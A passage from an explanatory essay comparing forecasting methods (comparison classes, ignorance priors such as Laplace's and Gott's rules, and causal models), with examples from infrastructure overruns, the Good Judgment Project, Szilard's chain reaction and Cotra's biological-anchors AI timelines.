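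The 2026 data raise a problem for the correction formula. Only 18% of the IT projects went more than 50% over budget, yet the average overrun was 73%, so a minority of disasters must account for much of the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution best fitted the projects that went over budget. In such a distribution, the share of cases above x falls in proportion to x^−α. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. They conclude that projects not built from standard modules carry "infinite and unpredictable risk". Any sample still has an average, but the next disaster may change it greatly, and a correlation means little when the variance is infinite. Percentiles remain usable, so the British uplifts are safer for such projects than a correction towards the mean.

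### A randomised test of training

Political questions are a harder test because it is less obvious what to compare them with. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the best-known attempt to forecast them. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events mostly between a month and a year away, such as a fatal violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013.

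The project randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them to look for comparison classes and base rates. It also covered averaging several estimates, using statistical models, updating on new evidence and avoiding common biases. Later versions added advice on political leaders and institutions. The scores below are averages on the original Brier scale, where lower is better, and include only volunteers who answered more than 30 questions in the year.

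| Year | No training | Training | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

A calibrated forecaster who always says 70% also has an expected score of 0.42. To score 0.38, she would have to say nearly 75% and be right that often. The improvement is modest, but remarkable for an hour's reading.

It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. In the first year, the project gave a third group a different module, on scenarios, which covered questioning assumptions, identifying the main causes and thinking through best and worst cases, but not comparison classes. Scores improved by 11%, statistically indistinguishable from the other module's 10%. The project then merged the two modules, so the later results reflect their combined effect. Trained forecasters also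 revised their answers more often, averaging 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year against 1.9 for the untrained, which may explain part of their advantage.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each explanation they wrote. Comparison classes were the only principle associated with significantly better scores. But the forecasters chose when to use them, and Kokotajlo worries that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier. The forecasters also ticked comparison classes for only 580 of 6,714 explanations, which is not many if comparison classes were the main reason for their accuracy.

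Kokotajlo still recommends using the outside view far more than people naturally do. A superforecaster he interviewed called it perhaps the most important part of the training, and Tetlock advises people to start from the comparison class and then adjust cautiously for the details. The experiment is compatible with that advice, but it supports careful thinking about causes just as much.

### Hanson on stories about the far future

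The economist Robin Hanson wants forecasters to use the outside view on unfamiliar questions too. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, uses his post *Beware the Inside View* to illustrate the method. More generally, he argues that detailed stories about the far future are more persuasive than accurate.

Details make a story easier to picture and therefore more convincing, but each detail is one more thing that has to come true. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, a listener may find every step plausible, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Kokotajlo reports a related point from Tetlock, that people give vivid stories so much probability that their figures for rival outcomes can add up to well over 100%. Kokotajlo caught himself doing this on the forecasting site Metaculus, when he was answering a series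 of questions about the chance of human extinction from various causes and noticed that his total was heading past 100%.

A story about the next century can't be tested against outcomes for decades, so its appeal is poor evidence that it is true. In terms of the formula, Hanson claims that ρ is close to zero for such stories and that forecasters should fall back on the comparison class. He compares advanced AI with earlier jumps in the growth rate of the world economy.

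The argument about details is sound for any particular story, but several stories can lead to the same outcome. If five independent stories each had a 26% chance and all led to the same outcome, that outcome would have a 78% chance. Similarly, some delay to the textbook was likely because there were many possible causes, even though each was unlikely. Distrusting detailed stories is therefore no reason to expect that nothing unusual will happen. Hanson's estimate of ρ also needs its own evidence, which would have to come from tallying how past stories about the far future turned out.

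### From many cases to few

The method has succeeded on questions that were new to the forecaster but that others had faced before. A city planning its first tram, for example, can draw on the experience of other cities. Flyvbjerg explains that the method suits infrastructure because most projects are unfamiliar locally but use well-known technology. He admits that a class is harder to find for new technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when forecasters use both with equal skill, but makes an exception for outcomes beyond all precedent. Hanson's extension requires the method to work in the cases that its supporters in planning set aside.

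The first difficulty with few cases is sampling error. Flyvbjerg's 33 bridges and tunnels had an average overrun of 33.8% and a standard deviation of 62.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 62.4/√33, or about 11 points. With three bridges and the same standard deviation, it would be about 36 points, and the planner could not tell whether bridges usually overrun at all. With one bridge, the planner could not estimate the spread. Fat tails would make small samples even less reliable.

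Forecasters of fusion power plant costs have no existing fleet to use as a comparison class. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), programmes such as STEP, Britain's prototype plant, therefore use fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport schemes instead. The paper questions whether risks carry over from one field to another, but considers this the only practical way to base corrections to cost estimates on data.

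The corrected estimate depends heavily on which field is used for comparison. If engineers estimate £10 billion for a fusion plant, adding the average overrun in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data raises that to £13.9 billion if the comparison is with rail, £16 billion if it is with aerospace and £22 billion if it is with nuclear power. A larger sample of railways would not help to choose between the three fields. But all three corrections raise the estimate, so a planner has good reason to suspect that £10 billion is too low, even without knowing which correction to use.

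Supporters can add that people also tend to see political problems as unique. Kokotajlo notes that people wrongly call crises such as the war in Syria unprecedented, because historical averages help more than they expect. He also found that people who forecast well on one type of geopolitical question tended to do well on others, so good forecasting habits may be fairly general. But nearly all of those questions resolved within a year, and he accepts that they provide no direct evidence about advanced AI.

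For a question with no precedent, both inputs to Kahneman and Tversky's formula are in doubt. Nobody can measure the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, because there have been no outcomes. The correlation need not be zero, and an expert who understands the mechanism may know something useful, though she cannot prove it from a track record. Supporters of comparison classes could reasonably reply that she should carry the burden of proof. But setting the correlation to zero only removes her intuition from the formula, and without a comparison class there is no average to replace it.

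## The case for ignorance priors

A forecaster without a usable comparison class still has to give a probability when a colleague needs one for a plan. Using the first figure that comes to mind would rely on the same untrained intuition that a class average would have corrected. Supporters of ignorance priors want a formal rule that uses only what the forecaster knows, so that two people who know equally little start from the same figure.

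### The principle of indifference

The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen tells its history in *Indifference* (1989). Leibniz had stated it by 1678, and in the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli used it to argue that the planets did not get their orbits by chance. All six planets then known orbit within 7.5° of the plane of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90°. If every tilt were equally likely, each planet would have one chance in 12 of lying so close, and the chance that all six would do so is about three in ten million.

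Bernoulli's calculation explained something astronomers already knew, but the naturalist Buffon used the principle to make a prediction. Suppose a needle is dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If every distance from the nearest line is equally likely, and so is every angle, the needle should cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times and counted crossings at very nearly that rate. That is impressive for a calculation that starts from ignorance, but it is partly due to the way people drop needles. Nobody can finely control the angle at which a needle lands, and a machine that laid every needle parallel to the lines would have given a different count.

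### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the principle to a chance that is itself unknown. Suppose that an event has the same chance p of happening on every trial, and that the forecaster has no idea what p is. The uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its density is 1 throughout. If the chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. The area under (1 − p)ⁿ is 1/(n + 1), so the new density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of m more failures over this density gives

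∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is the remainder, m/(n + m + 1). For a single trial this is 1/(n + 2). After s successes in n trials, the same method gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds, which is the observed success rate with one extra success and one extra failure added.

The philosopher John Norton, who denies that any probability can express ignorance, recounts Laplace's example. Laplace assumed that history was 5,000 years long, or about 1.8 million days, with a sunrise on every one. His rule puts the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million.

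Suppose an event could have happened in any of the past 70 years but never has. The chance that it happens in the next ten is 10/(70 + 10 + 1) = 10/81, or 12.3%. The choice of years as the unit is arbitrary, so the forecaster could instead count 840 months without the event and look 120 months ahead, which gives 120/961, or 12.5%.

| Length of a trial | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 without the event | Chance in the first ten years, before any record |
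|---|---|---|
| Decade | 11.1% | 50% |
| Year | 12.3% | 91% |
| Month | 12.5% | 99% |

The middle column barely changes, but the last one changes a lot. A uniform prior gives the event a 50% chance on the first trial, however short the trial is, so a forecaster who counts in months starts out nearly certain that it will happen within ten years. The choice of trial length matters little after seventy years without the event, but it matters more when the record is shorter. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts in decades and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next ten years, while the other counts in years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil propose using ever shorter trials, so that after T years without an event, the chance of one in the next t years approaches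 t/(T + t). For the 70-year example, that is 10/80, or 12.5%.

Working forecasters use the rule. Sevilla and Erdil mention that the forecasting group Samotsvety applied it to the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative publishes a spreadsheet formula that treats every day as a trial. RAND's formula holds the estimated daily chance fixed over the forecasting period, whereas Laplace's rule lowers it a little after each uneventful day. In the 70-year example, RAND's formula therefore raises the ten-year estimate from 12.5% to 13.3%, but over a few months the difference is almost zero.

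### What the rule takes for granted

As m grows, m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1, so Laplace's rule treats the event in the example as certain to happen eventually. It gives the event about an even chance of happening within 70 years and a 93% chance within a thousand. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2024) calls the equivalent result for the sunrise apparently counterintuitive, since the rule gives zero probability to the sun rising every day for ever, however many times it has already risen.

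The physicist Edwin Jaynes traced this to the prior. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he imagines finding an unlabelled jar of some compound in a laboratory. If one small sample dissolves in water, any chemist will conclude that the rest would too, yet Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Jaynes concluded that the uniform prior suits people who know that both outcomes are physically possible. For people who don't know this, he derived a prior proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which puts far more weight near 0 and 1. This prior handles the jar well, but after a run of nothing but failures it concentrates all its weight next to p = 0 and gives no usable forecast. That is a problem for forecasting unprecedented events, because a run of failures is the only data anyone has.

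A small doubt about whether the event is possible can therefore change the forecast a lot. Suppose the forecaster in the 70-year example starts with a 1% probability that the event can never happen, and otherwise uses the uniform prior on yearly trials. Seventy years without the event were certain if it is impossible, but had only a 1/71 chance if it is possible, because the uniform prior makes an early occurrence likely. The odds that the event is possible therefore fall from 99:1 to 99:71, which raises the probability that it is impossible from 1% to 42%. The forecast for the next decade is then 7.2%, compared with 12.3% without the initial doubt.

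The problem also affects rare events, though less severely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform prior makes a chance below 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in unusual circumstances and few have any particular tendency to succeed with probability 0.3456. Davidson argues in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the rule overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts at 50%. His generalisation replaces that starting probability with a lower one based on comparison classes or common sense.

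There is also more than one way to formalise ignorance. The same unknown can be expressed as a chance or as odds, and a prior that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a general rule that gives a forecaster equivalent priors whichever description she starts from. Roughly, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight where a single observation would distinguish better between neighbouring values. For an unknown chance p, it is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), a compromise between Laplace's prior and Jaynes's. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(2n + 2) chance of success, about half of Laplace's figure. In the example, it gives 6.4% for the next ten years.

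So the decimal place in 12.3% is spurious. Reasonable ways of expressing ignorance about an event known to be possible give answers from about 6% to 12%, and slightly doubting that the event is possible has a similar effect to changing the prior. Still, that range is much narrower than the spread of hunches that people with no relevant experience might give, and it rules out "almost certainly" as a forecast.

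### Gott's rule and the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached almost the same formula from a different starting point. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he reasoned that his holiday had nothing to do with the wall's history, so he was equally likely to have come at any point in its life. There was therefore a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half. At the start of that half, the wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. He told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

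Under Gott's rule, something of age T will last at least Y times as long again with probability 1/(1 + Y), so it will end within the next t years with probability t/(T + t). Sevilla and Erdil get the same formula by dividing time into very short intervals. If we treat 70 years without an event as a quiet period that is 70 years old, Gott's rule gives a 12.5% chance that it ends within ten years. For the wall, Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that it ends within 24 years, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 24/33, or 73%.

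One success with a 50% range is not much evidence, especially as Gott published the method only after the wall had fallen. He began a better test on the day his 1993 paper appeared, when 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. He predicted with 95% confidence that each would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already had. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their ranges. But the ranges were generous, with the top of each about 1,500 times the bottom.

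The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that even a perfect score would have proved little. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. A batch of plays picked without regard to age should bear this out, and so should a stadium full of people. But Gott makes predictions about particular things whose ages he knows, and for those the forecaster has to ask what share of things that reach that age go on to last much longer. Write S(t) for the share that last at least t years. The chance of lasting another Y times its age is then

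S((1 + Y)t) / S(t).

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. Things would then have no typical lifetime, since half as many would reach 20 years as reach ten, and half as many would reach 20 million years as reach ten million.

Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered Gott a bet on each dog, in which Gott would win $2,000 if it lived that long and lose $1,000 if it didn't. By his own rule Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total, but he declined, saying that he didn't make bets and that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. All six dogs were dead by 2008, before any could have doubled its age.

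Gott and Caves disagree less than the bet suggests. Gott says that people can predict their own lifetimes better with statistics on how long people live than with his rule, and he would not apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Caves calls the rule the "best bet" when no time scale can be identified, but the two disagree about how often that is the case. Most human institutions have recognisable time scales, such as the length of a career or a term of office, and a forecaster who knows of one is no longer ignorant in the sense the rule requires.

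### Quantities of unknown scale

Other questions are about how large something is. Suppose a forecaster has to estimate how many people speak a language that she knows only by name, and is confident only that the number lies between 100 and 100 million. A uniform prior over that range would make her 99% confident that the language has more than a million speakers, because 99% of the numbers in the range are above a million. She has no evidence to justify that confidence, so the uniform prior is less neutral than it looks.

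A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios. The range from 100 to 100 million covers six orders of magnitude, so 100 to 1,000 gets one sixth of the probability, and so does 10 million to 100 million. The chance of more than a million speakers falls from 99% to a third. If the bounds are a and b, the density at x is 1/(x ln(b/a)), and the chance that the quantity is below some value c is

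ln(c/a) / ln(b/a).

The median is the geometric mean of the bounds, √(ab), which here is 100,000 speakers.

Without the bounds, a total probability of 1 would have to be divided equally among infinitely many orders of magnitude, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this unbounded prior improper. It can still be useful if later evidence rules out both extremes, but it gives no forecast by itself.

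The upper bound affects the mean much more than the median. If the forecaster raises that bound from 100 million speakers to a billion, the median rises from 100,000 to about 316,000, a modest change on a scale this wide. The mean rises from 7.2 million to 62 million, almost in proportion to the bound, so anyone who bases a decision on the mean is mostly relying on the largest value the forecaster was willing to consider.

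### The cube factory

Van Fraassen thinks that philosophers have settled the argument over the principle of indifference and rejected the principle. He illustrates the problem with a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is less than 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and if every area is equally likely, the chance that a face is less than 1 cm² is 1/4. Their volumes go up to 8 cm³, and if every volume is equally likely, the chance that a cube is less than 1 cm³ is 1/8. All three calculations concern the same cubes and the forecaster knows equally little in each case, so the principle contradicts itself.

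The table compares the log-uniform prior with others, using the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 1 cm and 2 cm. It gives the chance under each prior that a side is shorter than 1.5 cm.

| Quantity that receives the prior | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Side, from 1 to 2 cm | 50% | 58% |
| Area of a face, from 1 to 4 cm² | 42% | 58% |
| Volume, from 1 to 8 cm³ | 34% | 58% |

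For volume, the uniform prior gives (1.5³ − 1)/(8 − 1), or 34%. The log-uniform prior gives ln(1.5³)/ln(2³), which equals the ln 1.5/ln 2 it gives for the side because the exponents cancel. They cancel for any power of the side, so the log-uniform prior avoids the contradiction in all of these cases.

But the log-uniform prior requires a smallest cube, and van Fraassen's factory has none. A forecaster who uses this prior to avoid choosing arbitrarily between length and volume therefore has to pick an arbitrary lower bound. If the smallest side is 1 mm, the prior gives a 77% chance of a side below 1 cm. If it is 0.1 mm, the chance is 87%.

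### Jaynes's argument from invariance

Jaynes had answered this kind of objection two decades before van Fraassen's book. He thought the principle of indifference fails because people have to judge which events are equally likely, and their intuition about that is poor. He proposed being indifferent between problems instead. If two people face problems that are the same in every respect they know about, they must use the same prior to be consistent.

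Suppose that one inspector measures the cubes in centimetres and another in inches, and that neither has any idea how big the cubes are. Their problems look identical, so they must use the same density f. But they are also measuring the same cubes, so whatever probability the first gives to a range of sizes, the second must give to that range after converting it. If converting means multiplying by q, the two requirements together say that

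f(x) = q f(qx)

for every x and q. Put x = 1 and this becomes f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density has to be proportional to 1/x. That is the log-uniform prior. Jaynes ran the same argument for the rate of a random process such as radioactive decay, with two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

Jaynes also believed that it resolved Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the lengths of the chords that random straight lines make across a circle. Different ways of choosing a line "at random" give different answers. Jaynes pointed out that the circle's exact position isn't specified, so the answer can't depend on it, and only one distribution of chords stays the same when the circle moves slightly. He expected experiments to agree, because a person throwing straws at a circle would need microscopic control to produce a different distribution. As with Buffon's needle, the symmetry is a physical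 fact about careless throwing as well as a feature of someone's ignorance.

The argument is convincing for a forecaster who has no idea of the scale, but forecasters usually know something about it, as Jaynes admitted. He wrote that no earthly problem stays the same when the scale changes from an atom to a galaxy, and that the reasoning holds only over the range that expresses our ignorance. The argument is therefore strongest when that range covers many orders of magnitude, as with the unknown language. An inspector who knows that the sides are between 1 and 2 cm already knows the scale to within a factor of two, and she would notice at once if a colleague reported them in inches. In her case, the 58% is little better justified than the 50%.

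Jaynes also stressed that a positive quantity is not necessarily a scale, so the forecaster has to decide which quantity to treat as one. Suppose a mathematical problem has been open for 70 years, and she wants a log-uniform prior for when somebody will solve it. If she applies the prior to the number of years still to come, from 1 to 1,000, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is 33%. If she applies it to the total time since somebody posed the problem, from 70 to 7,000 years, the chance is ln(80/70)/ln 100, or 3%. The two results differ because the first prior leaves out the 70 years of failure. Both priors are unaffected by a change of units, so the invariance argument narrows her choice of prior but doesn't determine whether she should take those 70 years into account.

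Jaynes hoped that further work would solve the general problem. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), a chapter of his textbook, still describes it as the "unfinished half of probability theory".

### What the supporters can still claim

Supporters of ignorance priors can admit that the priors always involve some judgement, because those judgements are at least visible. When a forecaster reports 12.3% from Laplace's rule, with yearly trials over 70 years, a critic can see everything that went into the number. If the critic thinks the event only became possible 35 years ago, he can change the 70 to 35, get 10/46, or 22%, and argue about the date. An expert's hunch has no stated assumption that he can change in this way. When AI researchers gave dates decades apart for tasks and occupations, even the people who ran the surveys could not say which assumption was responsible.

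An ignorance prior also guards against the overconfident ranges that people tend to give for unfamiliar quantities. The log-uniform prior for the unknown language spreads its 98% range over nearly six orders of magnitude, and few people would choose a range that wide unaided. Laplace's rule similarly lowers probabilities slowly. With yearly trials, it takes about 990 years without an event for the chance of one in the next ten years to fall to 1%. That estimate is too high if the event really is extremely rare, but the rule is useful to a forecaster who has no evidence of rarity and would otherwise have written "negligible".

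The strongest argument for ignorance priors is that new evidence changes them quickly. Laplace's uniform prior carries the weight of only two observations. A confident expert, by contrast, might put the chance of success at one in 1,000 and hold that view as firmly as if she had watched 1,000 trials. If the next ten trials bring three successes, the forecaster with the uniform prior moves from 50% to 33%, close to the observed 30%, while the expert moves from 0.1% to 0.4%.

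Disagreements between ignorance priors shrink in the same way. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the seven and a half years to 2030. With only the three most recent such earthquakes as data, a prior proportional to one over the rate gave 38% and Laplace's rule gave 24%. With a record of 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the same two methods gave 44% and 40%, respectively. For the unknown language, a single rough survey would be enough. If it found about 50,000 speakers and was probably right to within a factor of two, the forecaster could adopt its estimate almost unchanged, whether she had set her upper bound at 100 million or a billion.

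## The case for causal models over base rates

An ignorance prior suits someone who knows almost nothing about a question, and supporters of causal models think people are seldom that ignorant. The engineers who designed the first crewed Moon lander had no record of earlier landings but could still calculate how much fuel it needed.

Supporters also argue that base rates help least with unfamiliar questions, because statistics from past cases are less informative when the new case is less like them. They therefore see novelty as a reason to model the mechanism. Kokotajlo made this argument about AI takeoff, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended it at greatest length.

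### Another ball from the same barrel

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with experiments that favour the outside view. Shoppers who described detailed plans expected to finish their Christmas shopping more than a week before Christmas, while those who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing earlier work. The students would have predicted better by relying on that memory instead of their plans.

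Yudkowsky accepts these results and asks why the method works. Someone predicting when a student will hand in her homework can look at many earlier assignments. The new assignment differs from the earlier ones about as much as they differ from one another, and presumably the same habits produced them all. He compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after seeing many others drawn. If the student says this time will be different, the forecaster can reasonably bet against her.

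Hanson's outside view of advanced AI compares it with earlier jumps in economic growth, but those are a handful of events that have little in common with each other or with AI. Yudkowsky finds the comparison interesting but unconvincing. Hanson also warns people not to adjust the estimate by thinking about how AI would work, because inside views are unreliable. Yudkowsky objects more strongly to this warning. The experiments justify it for essays and Christmas shopping, but nobody has run comparable experiments on forecasts of new technologies. Yudkowsky later suggested a rule of thumb: if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view.

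A little statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose a class has n cases with standard deviation σ, and the forecaster uses their average to predict a new case. Suppose also that the new case comes from a different barrel, whose average differs from that of the class by an unknown amount with standard deviation τ. The typical error of the forecast is then

√(σ²(1 + 1/n) + τ²).

For Flyvbjerg's 33 bridges and tunnels, σ was 62.4 percentage points. If the new case is another ordinary bridge, τ is zero and the typical error is about 63 points. If it is the first space elevator, a forecaster might put τ at 200 points, which raises the typical error to 210. Adding data on a thousand more bridges would barely change that error, because a larger sample reduces only the 1/n term.

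The formula supports Yudkowsky's claim about base rates, but it gives no reason to think that a causal model would do better. The engineers' cost estimate for the space elevator might be off by 300 points, so supporters of causal models need separate evidence that their models work. Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by claiming little for causal models. He would use causal reasoning about AI only for "weak, vague predictions", such as the prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast. He distinguishes these from a student's claim that she will finish ten days early.

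Hanson replied in the comments that he had gone on debating Yudkowsky's arguments for years and had never tried to end the conversation. He sees the outside and inside views as two ends of a continuum, which runs from relying on surface features that have proved useful before to relying on hidden features and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well other people had done with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred that each side list the events it counts as evidence, without labels, and see how much they imply about AI. Both requests are fair, but Hanson's is harder for Yudkowsky to meet because nobody has yet tested a forecast about self-improving machines against a real one.

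### Szilard and the chain reaction

Nuclear energy is a test case whose outcome we know. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could trigger the same reaction in two more atoms, and the number of reactions would double at every step. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

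Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he could see that the idea might lead to a bomb. He could not have learned this from a comparison class, since nobody had ever released nuclear energy on a useful scale. The first atomic bomb exploded about eleven years after he applied for the patent.

But Szilard's model was incomplete, because he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. He first hoped beryllium would work and later tested indium, but both failed. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. Weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin. His reasoning had established what would happen if a suitable element existed, but only experiments could show that one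 did.

Rutherford also argued from a mechanism rather than a base rate. He knew that particles fired at nuclei mostly missed, so the experimenter used more energy than he got back. Enrico Fermi also had a causal model when he bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and concluded that he had made heavier elements. He had actually been splitting uranium, as the chemist Ida Noddack suggested at the time to little effect. Early in 1939, after fission had been established, Fermi still put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and in 1942 he led the team that achieved one.

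The story is therefore mostly a contest between causal models, and several of those that failed belonged to the best physicists alive. It can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people remember Szilard for having been right. A proper test would count how many of the confident claims about unprecedented mechanisms in, say, the patents and physics lectures of 1933 held up. Nobody appears to have done this. If one claim in twenty held up, someone who heard Szilard's idea in 1934 and could not judge the physics should have given it about a 5% chance. That is far higher than "moonshine" implies and more than enough for a government to act on, but much too low to justify confidence in the idea.

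### Biological anchors

Yudkowsky does not think that causal models usually yield dates. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, points out that people foresaw nuclear weapons and aeroplanes but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. The dialogue is mainly about a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI by making comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, which she called biological anchors. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

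According to Yudkowsky, when strong AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters have a reliable graph only for the first of these. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain, and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive then.

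Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with the brain are worthless for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect such AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and suspects that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it.

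Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that anyone unsure of their own forecast should move it towards a base-rate estimate. A character in the dialogue argues that a person who might be wrong ought to spread her probability more widely, which would push her median date for AI further into the future. Yudkowsky replies with an ignorance prior, which gives a chance of t/(T + t) that AI will be built in the next t years after T years without it. If humans have gone about 50,000 years without building AI, this rule puts the median date another 50,000 years away and implies a 98% chance that nobody will build it in the next thousand years, which is a confident forecast. Spreading probability over a very long period leaves little for the near future, so a forecaster can't settle what to believe by asking which distribution is widest.

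*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also on Astral Codex Ten, gives some evidence about who was right. It finds that most of Cotra's model held up well. She came close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source had found efficiency improving by about 68% a year on an old image-recognition task, and she lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on a transformative system. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

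That one number caused most of the error. Cotra's assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms together implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, but the measured figure was 10.7. At a constant rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower pace (12/log₁₀ 3.6) and about 12 years at the faster one. John Crox checked Davidson's later version of the model against measurements by the research group Epoch and found that the new figures moved its central date from 2043 to 2030.

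Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and Astral Codex Ten thinks he was basically right. He had also expected a paradigm change to make her calculations irrelevant, but the blog judged that none had come. Both verdicts are provisional because human-level AI had not yet arrived. The episode is mildly encouraging for causal models, because Cotra had written out her assumptions and others could find the faulty one and replace it. The encouragement is limited because the faulty assumption was an adjustment she made by judgement, with no past outcomes from which to learn which way to adjust.

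### Modesty and deference

Some people accept that causal models are useful but distrust their own. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) calls this attitude "modest epistemology" and argues against it. A strictly modest person follows the balance of opinion among people who know at least as much as she does, and counts her own conviction as a single vote. She can cite a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two ideal reasoners start from the same prior, and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their opinions must be the same. If two people in that situation still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the theorem does not show which.

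Yudkowsky would ask whether the experts have an incentive to get the answer right. An amateur should defer to the market on share prices, because traders profit by correcting mispricing. But an outsider who thinks a central bank has made a mistake can't profit by correcting it, and the officials may lose nothing personally by being wrong. Yudkowsky therefore felt free to side with economics bloggers who thought Japan's central bank had kept monetary policy too tight.

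Critics answered that he trusted those bloggers partly because of their good record, so a modest person could have reached the same conclusion. They also pointed out that his argument requires both that experts are wrong fairly often and that an outsider can tell when. The second is much harder to show. On questions without precedent, the experts' lack of trained intuition weakens the case for deferring to them, but an outsider has had no more feedback than they have, so she needs some other reason to trust her own model.

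### What people now call the outside view

Much of the standing of base rates comes from experiments on comparison classes, and Kokotajlo thinks other practices have borrowed it. In *Taboo "Outside View"* he lists things he has heard people describe as taking the outside view:

| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Using a comparison class | Counting how often similar projects failed |
| Extrapolating a trend | Continuing the growth of world output |
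| Mixing several methods | Averaging three estimates by feel |
| Correcting for a bias | Choosing a later date because one's friends are enthusiasts |
| Deferring to a crowd | Adopting the median of an expert survey |
| Distrusting strange claims | Doubting a forecast that sounds like science fiction |
| Citing a prior | Calling an event unlikely because it feels rare |

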